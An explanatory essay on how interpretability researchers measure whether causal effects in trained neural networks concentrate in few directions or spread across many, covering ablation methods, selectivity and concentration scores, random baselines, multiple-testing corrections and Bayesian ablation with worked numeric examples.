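# Dimension selectivity in trained networks: whether causal effects concentrate in few directions or spread across many

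## What is a selective dimension, and what would modularity add?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through several layers of arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies and adds them, and produces a new list. Training adjusts the multipliers until the outputs come out right, but nobody specifies what the numbers in each list should represent. One way to find out where a trained network processes grammar, for example, is to disturb part of a list, let the network finish its computation, and see which tasks get worse.

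A dimension is selective, in the causal sense, if disturbing it harms one task and spares others, rather than harming every task a little. A network is modular if its different computations depend on parts that a researcher can disturb separately. A network can have a selective dimension without being modular, and it can be modular even if none of its neurons is selective.

### Hidden states, units and directions

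A network's *hidden state* at a layer is the list of numbers it holds there while it processes an input. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies two language models whose hidden states have 1,536 and 4,096 numbers at every layer. Three numbers are enough to show the ideas, so suppose the hidden state is (2, 1, 5).

Each position in the list is a *unit*, or neuron, and its number is its activation. A *direction* is a weighted combination of units, written as a vector of length one. For example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) mixes the first two units and gives the third no weight. The hidden state's value along this direction is the sum of the products of matching entries: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. A single unit is also a direction, since (1, 0, 0) gives the first number. A *dimension* is one coordinate, or a direction along a given axis. The axes may be the network's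 own units or those of a code that a researcher fitted afterwards.

*Ablation* means removing a unit, a direction or a larger component by setting its activity to zero, to its average, or to a value from another input. Setting the first unit to zero gives (0, 1, 5). Removing the direction means multiplying it by its reading, which gives (1.2, 1.6, 0), and subtracting the result from the hidden state, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5). The reading along the direction is now zero, although both units it mixes are still nonzero.

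A *subspace* is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. For example, the first two units span a plane inside the three-number space. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls a subspace basis-aligned if a group of neurons makes it up, and non-basis-aligned if it cuts across them. Researchers can test every neuron and, in principle, every group of neurons, though *n* neurons form 2ⁿ groups. But there are infinitely many slanted directions, so researchers need an outside tool, such as a classifier trained on hidden states, to find candidates.

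### Local and distributed codes

The obvious way to represent three animals with three units is to give each animal its own unit: chimpanzee is (1, 0, 0), gorilla (0, 1, 0) and gibbon (0, 0, 1). Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation. Their chapter became a standard statement of connectionism, the programme of explaining thought through networks of simple units. It argued for a less familiar scheme, the *distributed representation*, in which many units help represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. For example, chimpanzee might be (1, 1, 0), gorilla (1, 0, 1) and gibbon (0, 1, 1).

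The distributed code is attractive because it generalises. Suppose the network learns that chimpanzees like onions by strengthening the connections from the chimpanzee's active units to an "onions" output. This changes nothing for gorillas in the local code, but in the distributed code the gorilla pattern shares a unit with the chimpanzee pattern, so the gorilla gets half of the new association without separate training. If gorillas detest onions, this overlap is unhelpful, and Hinton and his co-authors call it interference.

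Losing a unit also affects the two codes differently. If the first unit is deleted, the local code can no longer represent chimpanzees, but the other two animals are unaffected. The distributed code is left with (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are weaker patterns but still distinct.

Neuroscientists had been having a similar argument since the 1960s. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that Jerome Lettvin proposed "grandmother cells", which respond to one familiar person, at about the same time as Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells for categories of object. Electrodes in epilepsy patients' brains later recorded a neuron that fired for different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. It looked like a grandmother cell, but it did not fire when Aniston was pictured with Brad Pitt, and it also fired for her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Rodrigo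 Quian Quiroga, who led the recordings, did not consider such neurons grandmother cells as originally proposed. *The Value of Failure in Science* traces how that idea gave way to sparse coding, in which a small group of neurons represents each item.

Distributed codes are compatible with modules. Hinton and his co-authors expected a brain to have separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with a distributed code inside each. They described such representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale."

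### Response selectivity and causal selectivity

The Aniston recordings show which pictures made a cell fire, but not whether the patient needed that cell to recognise Aniston. *Response selectivity* is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class or task than to others, and researchers can measure it by observation alone. *Causal selectivity* is the extent to which disturbing a direction changes one task but not the others, and researchers must intervene to measure it.

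Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that machine learning adopted from neuroscience the practice of measuring response selectivity and the assumption that a selective neuron must be responsible for something. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a text-predicting network whose activity tracks whether a passage is favourable or hostile. When other researchers ablated it, the network could still detect sentiment about as well as before, presumably because other units carried the same information. A unit can also respond reliably to something that no later layer uses.

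The same gap appears in language models when researchers decide which neurons count as "Chinese" or "English". *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) ranked neurons by how differently they fire for the two languages and, separately, by an estimate of how much perturbing them would change the model's predictions. The rankings diverged because a neuron can be highly active on Chinese text and still have little effect on how well the model predicts that text.

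In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a model's refusal of harmful requests to explain what each kind of evidence supports. If a classifier can predict refusal from the hidden state at some layer, refusal is decodable there. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the hidden state and the refusal. If replacing the hidden state changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown that the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested, but not that the layer contains *the* mechanism of refusal.

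### Concentration, selectivity and modularity

People use "selective" loosely for three different findings from interventions. *Concentration* is the share of the total causal effect that falls on the few strongest directions. *Causal selectivity* describes which tasks a given direction affects. A network is *modular* if its different computations rely on parts that a researcher can disturb separately.

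Four invented networks show how these properties can occur separately. Each network has four directions and two tasks, A and B. Each cell gives the points of accuracy lost on A and on B when a researcher removes one direction, and the losses in every row add up to 80.

| Network | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 | Share of strongest direction | Any selective direction? | Modular on these axes? |
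|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 40 / 40 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100% | no | no |
| Lone specialist | 56 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 70% | yes | no |
| Separate halves | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 20 | 25% | yes | yes |
| Even spread | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 25% | no | no |

The bottleneck is as concentrated as a network can be, but it has no selectivity. The lone specialist has a direction that matters a great deal to A and not at all to B, but it isn't modular because no part of it serves B alone. The network with separate halves is modular, although its effects are no more concentrated than those of the even spread.

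Real measurements differ in the same ways. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 46 tasks in six language models, found strong causal selectivity in neurons picked out for language tasks. Ablating them disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found a smaller selective effect for words with two meanings. Ablating neurons selective for one sense in GPT-2, an early language model, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other.

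A *double dissociation* distinguishes the separate halves from the lone specialist. Damage to one part harms task A much more than task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. The idea comes from the study of brain injury. Paul Broca's patients could no longer speak but could still understand speech, while Carl Wernicke's produced jumbled speech and could not understand it. Post-mortems found the damage in different places. *Methods matter* explains that researchers infer a causal link from a lesion that impairs one function and spares another, but with more confidence when a second lesion shows the opposite pattern. With only the first lesion, task A may simply be more fragile than task B.

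The second half of a double dissociation is often harder to show. When Wu and his co-authors ablated the neurons that their causal estimate ranked highest for Chinese, predictions of Chinese suffered more than predictions of English in all 17 models tested. Ablating the neurons ranked highest for English reliably harmed English more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. A weaker test, which adds the two differences together, was positive in every model, so some language-specific structure exists. The count of five also depends on how the neurons are chosen, since ranking them by activity made the English half more reliable and the Chinese half less so. Some neuropsychologists also doubt that a double dissociation implies separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that distributed networks without modules can produce the same pattern.

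The table's last column includes the qualifier "on these axes" because two tasks can look entangled on one set of axes and separate on another. Suppose that, with the earlier hidden state (2, 1, 5), task A uses the reading along (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is 2, and task B uses the reading along (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is 1. Setting the first unit to zero changes the readings to 0.8 and −0.6, and setting the second to zero changes them to 1.2 and 1.6. Both tasks get the wrong number in each case, so a researcher who tests only units will conclude that the tasks are entangled. Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), however, reduces A's reading to 0 and leaves B's at 1, while removing the other direction reduces B's reading to 0 and leaves A's at 2. The two directions therefore show a perfect double dissociation, even though no single unit is selective.

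Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) base their argument on this possibility in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Many networks show what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, with each unit responding to a combination of features or tasks, and researchers have often taken that as evidence against modularity. Saha and her co-authors reply that a computation can be modular even if the neurons are not specialised. They count a network as modular if ablating each of two subspaces impairs one computation and preserves the other, however the subspaces lie relative to the units. For the same reason, I think the even spread in the table leaves the question open, because there may or may not be other axes that split it cleanly.

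### Four ways to hold information for several tasks

So far we have considered only whether performance on each task gets better or worse. Ma and his co-authors ask how a network stores information that several later operations will need. For example, a language model that has read a short program and now holds the state of its variables might next have to run another line, check a claim about a variable, or copy one value into another. Two hidden states can give the same answer to the present question but different answers later, such as after an instruction to add one. The question therefore covers everything the hidden state allows the model to do next. An *interface* is a compact code, fitted to the hidden state, that can be used to predict or change those later computations. There are four candidates.

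In a Shared interface, every operation uses the same code. In a Local interface, each operation has its own code, even if the codes contain mostly the same facts. A Mixture has shared and private parts, and a gate that depends on the operation sets how much of each to use. A Distributed interface spreads the information over several components, none of which serves as the central code.

These names overlap confusingly with the older vocabulary. Hinton's contrast is about items and units, whereas this one is about operations and codes. A Shared interface may well be a distributed representation in the 1986 sense, with each fact spread across hundreds of neurons.

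The expected pattern of damage differs between arrangements. Corrupting a Shared code should harm every operation that uses it, much as in the bottleneck network. Corrupting one Local code should harm one operation, and corrupting a second should harm a different one, completing a double dissociation. In a Mixture, the result depends on whether the damage falls on the common part or a private one. Under a Distributed interface, losing any single component should do relatively little harm. The arrangement does not determine how concentrated the effects are, though. A Shared code may have dozens of dimensions, and only measurement can show whether a handful of them produce most of the causal effect.

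### Why the number of directions matters

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network does by examining its internals, and much of it relies on having few directions to examine. If one direction carries an effect, a researcher can inspect it, monitor it while the model runs, and edit it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a method that computes the difference between the average hidden states of examples with and without an unwanted concept, then trains the model with a penalty for relying on that direction. The same direction can serve as a monitor afterwards, but only if training has not moved the concept elsewhere, so the method has to include a check for this.

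When an effect depends on many directions, a single-direction account can fail without any obvious sign. Someone editing the model may remove the one known direction while the others still produce the behaviour. A simple test can sometimes reveal the problem. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies models that can report when a researcher has added a concept's vector to their hidden state. For some pairs of concepts, adding either the first vector minus the second or the second minus the first triggered detection. If detection depended on one linear direction, at most one of these differences could trigger it.

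Sparse autoencoders can also mislead researchers. These auxiliary networks rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers commonly treat each direction as one feature. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that when a feature occupies a subspace of several dimensions, the standard training objective favours more directions inside that subspace than are needed to span it. A researcher would then count many narrow features where the network has one broad one, and could mistake a single computation for several specialised ones.

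## How is the causal effect of one direction measured?

To measure the causal effect of each direction, the researcher chooses a set of directions, decides how to disturb them, scores every task with and without each disturbance, and enters the differences in a table with a row for each direction and a column for each task. The researcher then calculates both concentration and selectivity from this table. Each step involves choices, some of which change the result several-fold.

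### Choosing the axes

The directions can be the network's own units or combinations of units, such as the coordinates of a learned code, the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, or the difference between two average hidden states. Researchers should pick directions with one set of examples and measure their effects with another. Otherwise some directions will be picked through luck, and the same luck will inflate their measured effects. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they used half of 1,000 sentence pairs to find the most responsive 1% of units and the other half to measure the damage from ablating them.

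A language model holds a separate hidden state for every token (a word or part of a word), so the researcher must also decide where to intervene. Researchers who test a sparse autoencoder's directions usually pick the token at which each direction is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six autoencoders from the same starting point, so that a given direction meant the same thing in all of them. A direction was most active at the same token in two autoencoders in only 13.9% of comparisons. When Noël measured each autoencoder's directions at their own most active tokens, 7.6% of the variation in effects seemed to come from particular directions having different effects in different autoencoders. That figure fell to roughly zero when Noël used the same tokens for every autoencoder.

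Testing thousands of units one by one is slow, so many researchers first estimate the effects. They multiply a unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with that activation. The estimate is exact if the score is a linear function of the activation, but can be badly wrong otherwise. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) therefore uses it only to choose which units to test, then intervenes on those units and measures the effects.

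### Choosing the intervention

Let *u* be a direction of length one and *a* the hidden state's reading along it. Every intervention on that direction replaces *a* with some other value *c* and leaves the rest of the hidden state *h* alone:

h′ = h + (c − a)u

The interventions differ only in the choice of *c*. In the earlier example, the hidden state (2, 1, 5) has a reading of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the average reading over many inputs is 1.5, and another input, drawn at random, has a reading of −1.

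| Intervention | New reading | New hidden state | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 5) | Zero stands for "no information" |
| Mean ablation | 1.5 | (1.7, 0.6, 5) | The average is a neutral value |
| Resample ablation | −1 | (0.2, −1.4, 5) | A value from another input fits with the rest of this state |
| Fixed step of length 1 | 3 | (2.6, 1.8, 5) | Equal steps are equally large disturbances in all directions |

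Mueller and colleagues object to zero ablation because zero has no inherent meaning for a neuron, whose normal activation may be far from it. They consider the mean more principled. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only the deviation, so the two methods should agree when the average is close to zero. Kryvosheieva and her co-authors found this agreement in five of their seven models, where average activations were near zero and the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher across phenomena. In GPT-2 XL, whose averages are often not near zero, the correlation was 0.541.

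The choice between zero and mean ablation can also change how much the selected units differ from random ones. Under zero ablation, Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured an average accuracy loss of 7.61% for selected units and 1.68% for random ones. Under mean ablation the losses were 7.88% and 5.82%, so the gap shrank by about two thirds. In other cases the choice hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads, components that move information between tokens, from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads.

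Counterfactual ablation is more targeted. It takes the replacement value from a matched input that differs in one respect. To study how a model chooses between "is" and "are", for example, a researcher can run it on "The key" and insert activations from "The keys". This isolates grammatical number, but it finds only components that respond to that contrast, and someone has to write suitable pairs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compared methods on the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Counterfactual ablation of the model's language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks and 0.4 on others, while mean ablation lowered it by 6.2 and 0.6. The neurons are selective by either method, but the ratio of the two losses is 49 with counterfactual ablation and about 10 with mean ablation.

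Such gaps arise partly because ablation can do harm in two ways. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, in which the network loses information about the input, from "spoofing", in which the replacement value gives later layers false information. For example, a resampled value might indicate that the sentence is about a different person. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average. A constant contains no information about the current input, so any harm that zero, mean or resample ablation does beyond that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing.

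The test used GPT-2 small and sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was only 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. On this task, most of the apparent importance of a typical component therefore came from the replacement value. The ranking of components also depended on the ablation method. The ranking from counterfactual ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation but only 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation.

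If the score is linear with slope *g* along the direction, changing the reading from *a* to *c* changes the score by g(c − a). A fixed step therefore measures the slope, while ablation measures the slope multiplied by the distance the reading moves. If later layers are very sensitive to a direction whose reading is the same for every input, a step along it will have a large effect and mean ablation will have none. Ablation measures how much the network depends on the direction for the inputs tested, while a step measures how much changing the direction could affect the score. Dividing an ablation's effect by the size of the change it makes gives a figure closer to the one from a fixed step. Noël found that this division alone could reverse a comparison on identical data, so a report should state whether its effects were divided this way.

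### When the disturbed state is unnatural

All of these interventions can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose a network has two units and its natural hidden states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Copying the second unit's value from the second state into the first gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. With enough such swaps, the same thing happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the units.

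This is harmless if the unnatural part of the state doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, and the intervention may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted silent pathways of this kind in four language models, so they knew which interventions relied on them. Measuring distance from the natural states did not identify the false successes. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at this, where 0.5 is chance. A better test keeps later units within their usual ranges and checks whether the effect remains. It worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside those ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

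This test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but about 30% in one setting with unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen had deliberately kept the search from using the directions that normally carry the answer. The risk seems greatest when researchers use optimisation to find the most effective direction, because the search selects any pathway that works. The evidence is more reassuring for ordinary ablations, although the test could have missed pathways that keep every unit in its usual range.

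### Filling the table of effects

The entry for direction *i* and task *j* is the score on the task without the disturbance, minus the score with it:

E(i, j) = m_j(undisturbed) − m_j(direction i disturbed)

A positive entry means the disturbance hurt performance. The score *m* can be accuracy, but accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, so it misses small effects. Many researchers prefer the model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) or its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the right answer).

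*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) shows why it matters whether an effect is measured in logits or probabilities. It studies a network that fills in number puzzles, on boards where two cells each have only one possible digit left. Ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the logit of its correct digit by 11.4 and raised the logit of the other cell's correct digit by only 0.66. The probability of the first digit fell by 0.59, and because probabilities add up to one, nearly all of that went to the second cell's digit. Measuring in probabilities therefore makes the ablation seem to greatly benefit the second cell, even though its logit barely changed.

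Columns may also need rescaling, because some tasks lose accuracy more easily than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each ablation with ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components. They take the accuracy left after the random ablation, subtract the accuracy left after the chosen one, and divide by the original accuracy. A fragile task loses a lot of accuracy in both cases, so the subtraction largely cancels out its fragility.

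### Scoring selectivity

Selectivity compares the entries across a row. Let *on* be the size of a direction's effect on its target task, and *off* the size of its largest effect on any other task, ignoring signs. A simple score is

S = (on − off) / (on + off)

The score is 1 if the direction affects only its target, 0 if another task changes just as much, and negative if another task changes more. The puzzle neurons score (11.4 − 0.66) / (11.4 + 0.66) = 0.89. An alternative is to subtract the mean off-target effect from the on-target effect. Here are both measures for three invented directions, with task A as the target:

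| Direction | A | B | C | On-target minus mean off-target | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 1 | 28.5 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Direction 2 harms B as much as A, but averaging B with C makes the off-target harm look half as large. Direction 3 gets a perfect score although it has little effect, so the score should be reported with the size of the effect. Using the worst off-target effect also tends to lower S as a researcher adds tasks, because the largest of many noisy entries is large partly by chance.

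Li and Subramani used the difference from the mean, which they call the specificity gap, for sets of components rather than single directions. In five language models, they found a set for each of six tasks and measured how much removing each set lowered accuracy on every task. For sets of whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately), the average gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they chose the components. For sets of individual neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points. The same models therefore look unselective or quite selective depending on the size of the components removed.

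### Scoring concentration

Measuring concentration means comparing the entries within a column. To study the network as a whole, a researcher can first add the columns together. Let e₁, e₂, …, e_d be the sizes of the effects of *d* directions, and let pᵢ be eᵢ divided by the sum of all *d* sizes. There are three common measures of concentration.

- The top-*k* share is the sum of the *k* largest values of pᵢ.
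- The entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 0 if one direction has all the effect and ln *d* if all directions have equal effects. Raising *e* to the power H converts it into an effective number of directions.
- The participation ratio is (Σ eᵢ)² / Σ eᵢ², another effective number. If *n* directions have equal effects and the others have none, it equals *n*.

Suppose a code has 64 dimensions, of which seven have an effect of 2.0 and the other 57 have an effect of 0.1. The seven add up to 14 and the rest to 5.7, so the top-seven share is 14 / 19.7, or 71%. The squared effects add up to 7 × 4 + 57 × 0.01 = 28.57, so the participation ratio is 19.7² / 28.57 = 13.6. If the 57 small effects were 0.5 instead, the top-seven share would fall to 33% and the participation ratio would rise to 42.8.

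| Measure | Small effects of 0.1 | Small effects of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 19.7 | 42.5 |
| Top-seven share | 71% | 33% |
| Effective number from entropy | 23.4 | 53.8 |
| Participation ratio | 13.6 | 42.8 |

The effect is fairly concentrated in the first code, but in the second code, two thirds of it comes from dimensions outside the top seven. The participation ratio is lower than the entropy-based number in both columns because squaring gives large effects more weight. Neither number is the true count of dimensions with some effect, which is 64 in both codes.

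### How much would a random direction do?

Researchers often compare the effect of their best direction with the effects of random ones. In a wide network, the best direction will have a much larger effect even if the network has no unusual structure, as the example of a linear readout shows.

Suppose the score is the weighted sum w · h. A step of length one along *u* changes it by w · u. The best direction points along *w* itself, and its effect is the length of *w*. For any other direction, the effect is that length multiplied by the component of *u* along *w*. If *u* is random, no axis is special, and the squares of its *d* components add up to 1, so each squared component averages 1/*d*. In high dimensions a single component follows a nearly normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. The average size of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which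 gives

average random effect / best effect ≈ √(2 / (πd))

The best direction therefore has about 10 times the effect of the average random one when *d* is 64, 49 times when it is 1,536 and 80 times when it is 4,096. The models that Ma and colleagues mainly study have widths of 1,536 and 4,096.

These ratios are the same whether or not the effect is concentrated in a few units. For example, one network's readout might have weights (1, 0, …, 0) on 64 units, while another's gives every unit a weight of 1/8. Both weight vectors have length one, so in both networks the best direction has an effect of 1 and a random one averages about 0.1. This roughly tenfold difference is therefore not evidence of concentration. The participation ratio, computed from the effects of a step along each unit in turn, does differ. It is 1 in the first network and 64 in the second.

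The result also depends on the score. Some researchers measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with the square of a small change. The average squared component is exactly 1/*d*, so by this measure the best direction has 64, 1,536 or 4,096 times the effect of the average random one, depending on *d*.

A more useful baseline for concentration is the same model with readout weights that point in a random direction relative to the chosen axes. The participation ratio is then about 2d/π, or 41 for 64 dimensions, and the top seven dimensions have about 28% of the total effect. The second code in the example is close to this baseline, with a participation ratio of 42.8 and a top-seven share of 33%. The first, at 13.6 and 71%, is far more concentrated.

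Real networks are not linear, so researchers also measure random baselines directly. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares neurons that seem to carry a concept with random sets of the same size. A few random sets included neurons that much of the network depends on, and removing them did enormous damage. Drawing more sets kept increasing the measured spread of effects, so the paper reports the raw difference from the random average instead of dividing it by the spread.

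### Testing many directions at once

Researchers usually use *p*-values to judge which of 64 measured effects are distinguishable from noise. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the true effect were zero. If all 64 true effects were zero, about three would still pass a cut-off of 0.05 by chance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected proportion of false positives among the dimensions that pass. The researcher chooses a tolerated proportion *q*, sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank *k* at which the *p*-value is at most *kq*/*m*. Every dimension up to that rank passes. With 64 tests and *q* = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 / 64 = 0.0008 for the smallest *p*-value and 7 × 0.05 / 64 = 0.0055 for the seventh smallest. Exactly seven dimensions pass if the seventh *p*-value is within its limit and every later one exceeds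 its own. Ma and his co-authors applied this correction to the 64 dimensions of their code, and seven passed.

Such a count is a poor measure of concentration, because a dimension can fail the test and still have an effect. If each measurement in the two codes above has a standard error of 0.5, an effect of 2.0 is four standard errors from zero, with a *p*-value of about 0.00006. Effects of 0.5 and 0.1 have *p*-values of about 0.32 and 0.84. If every estimate is close to its true value, the same seven dimensions pass the test in both codes, although they account for 71% of the total effect in one and 33% in the other.

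If the researcher collects 16 times as many examples, the standard error falls to 0.125. An effect of 0.5 is then four standard errors from zero, so all 64 dimensions of the second code pass, up from seven, even though the network has not changed. In the first code, still only seven dimensions pass.

Noise also distorts measures of concentration, because taking the absolute value of each effect turns negative estimates into positive ones. With a standard error of 0.5, dimensions whose true effect is 0.1 will appear to average 0.41, and those whose true effect is 0.5 will appear to average 0.58. The two codes will look much more alike than they are, and the first will seem more spread out than it is. A researcher should repeat the measurements until the errors are small compared with the weak effects, or estimate how much of the apparent effect noise alone would produce.

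When the *p*-values come from random baselines, the number of random draws also limits what the test can detect. *Calibrated concept profiles* uses 320 random sets for each of 16 concepts, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/321, or about 0.003115. It applies the Holm correction, which is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg and compares the smallest of the 16 *p*-values with 0.05/16, or 0.003125. Eight concepts passed at the end of training. With 64 dimensions and Benjamini–Hochberg, 320 draws would be too few to confirm a dimension if it were the only strong one. Its *p*-value would have to be no higher than 0.05/64, or about 0.0008, which requires at least 1,279 draws.

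### Bayesian ablation

A table of single effects misses anything that shows up only when several units are removed together. Let Δ(i) be the loss from removing unit *i* and Δ(i, j) the loss from removing both *i* and *j*. Their interaction is

I(i, j) = Δ(i, j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j)

If two units carry the same information, removing either one may leave performance unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 10 points. Testing each unit separately would then show two effects of zero and miss the 10-point interaction. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) attributes its negligible single-unit effects to this redundancy. Testing every combination of units is the most thorough way to detect such interactions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* does this for groups of 12 neurons, which requires 4,096 interventions per group, and each additional neuron doubles the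 number.

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, summarise all the combinations of removed units as a probability distribution. A standard ablation removes a set of units and measures performance. Nam and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to calculate which units were probably left on, given that the network performed well.

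The small network learned from human ratings of 350 animals and 2,896 features, with the features grouped into 36 classes. Given "elephant" and the class "category", for example, it should produce features such as "is an animal". Each class is a task, and a layer of 24 units represents the current task. The experiment applies masks to this layer. Each mask is a list of 24 zeros and ones, where a zero switches off the corresponding unit, so there are about 16.8 million possible masks.

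Each mask gets a weight proportional to p/(1 − p), where *p* is the network's accuracy on a task under that mask. A mask with 95% accuracy therefore gets 19 times the weight of one with 50%. Weighting by accuracy alone would give it only 1.9 times the weight, so good masks would hardly stand out.

For each unit, the researchers then work out the probability that it is on across the weighted masks. If the task needs the unit, this probability is near 1. If the unit interferes with the task, it is near 0. If the unit is irrelevant, it is about one half. The entropy of this on-or-off choice, in bits, is near 0 in the first two cases and 1 in the last, so Nam and colleagues define

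importance of unit i = 1 − Hᵢ

spread = d − Σ Hᵢ

Spread is the sum of the importances. If seven of the 24 units are indispensable and the other 17 are irrelevant, the spread is 7. The entropy of the distribution over masks is then 17 bits, because each irrelevant unit can be on or off freely. Higher entropy here means that fewer units matter, which is the opposite of what it means for the entropy of effects in the previous measure of concentration.

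Across ten trained copies of the network, a unit's importance had a correlation of 0.661 with its activity, and many highly active units had little importance. Tasks that the network learned later tended to rely on fewer units. The units' contributions were also largely independent. The entropy of the whole distribution was only 4.62% lower than the sum of the single-unit entropies, which it would equal if the units did not interact at all. The paper therefore calls the representations "predominantly modular", meaning that units contribute separately, not that different tasks use different units.

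The tasks shared many of their units. Knowing that a particular unit was on reduced uncertainty about the task by typically about 4.21%, whereas knowing the whole mask reduced it by 82.6% on average. Nam and colleagues conclude that the network identifies tasks through combinations of units, with each unit contributing to several tasks. Single units here are therefore poor indicators of the task, even though their effects hardly interact.

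The importance measure also has a weakness, because it doesn't capture redundancy between units. Suppose a task needs at least one of two units. Three of their four on/off settings work, so each unit is on in two thirds of the successful masks and has an importance of only 0.08. The redundancy lowers their combined entropy to 14% below the sum of their separate entropies. A researcher therefore needs both the importance scores and the combined entropy.

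It is unclear how well the method would work on a large language model. The network in this experiment has a layer that only represents the task, and language models have no such layer. A 64-dimensional code would also have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ masks, so a researcher could test only a sample of them.

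## Do units that respond selectively also matter causally?

Selective units sometimes matter causally, but selectivity alone is a poor guide to causal importance. Researchers have removed highly selective units and found that performance stayed the same or, in some cases, improved. These results are hard to interpret, because a network can use a unit and still do well without it.

### The early experiments, 2018 to 2022

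The debate began with image classifiers that are small by today's standards. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested a simple network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer one for the much larger ImageNet collection. A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, each of which produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The researchers treated each map as one unit.

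They scored response selectivity by comparing a unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, μ_max, with its average for all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity score of 0.5. The researchers set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose on test images. In the digit network, selectivity and the rise in loss had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In the ten-class network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to raise the loss less when removed. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

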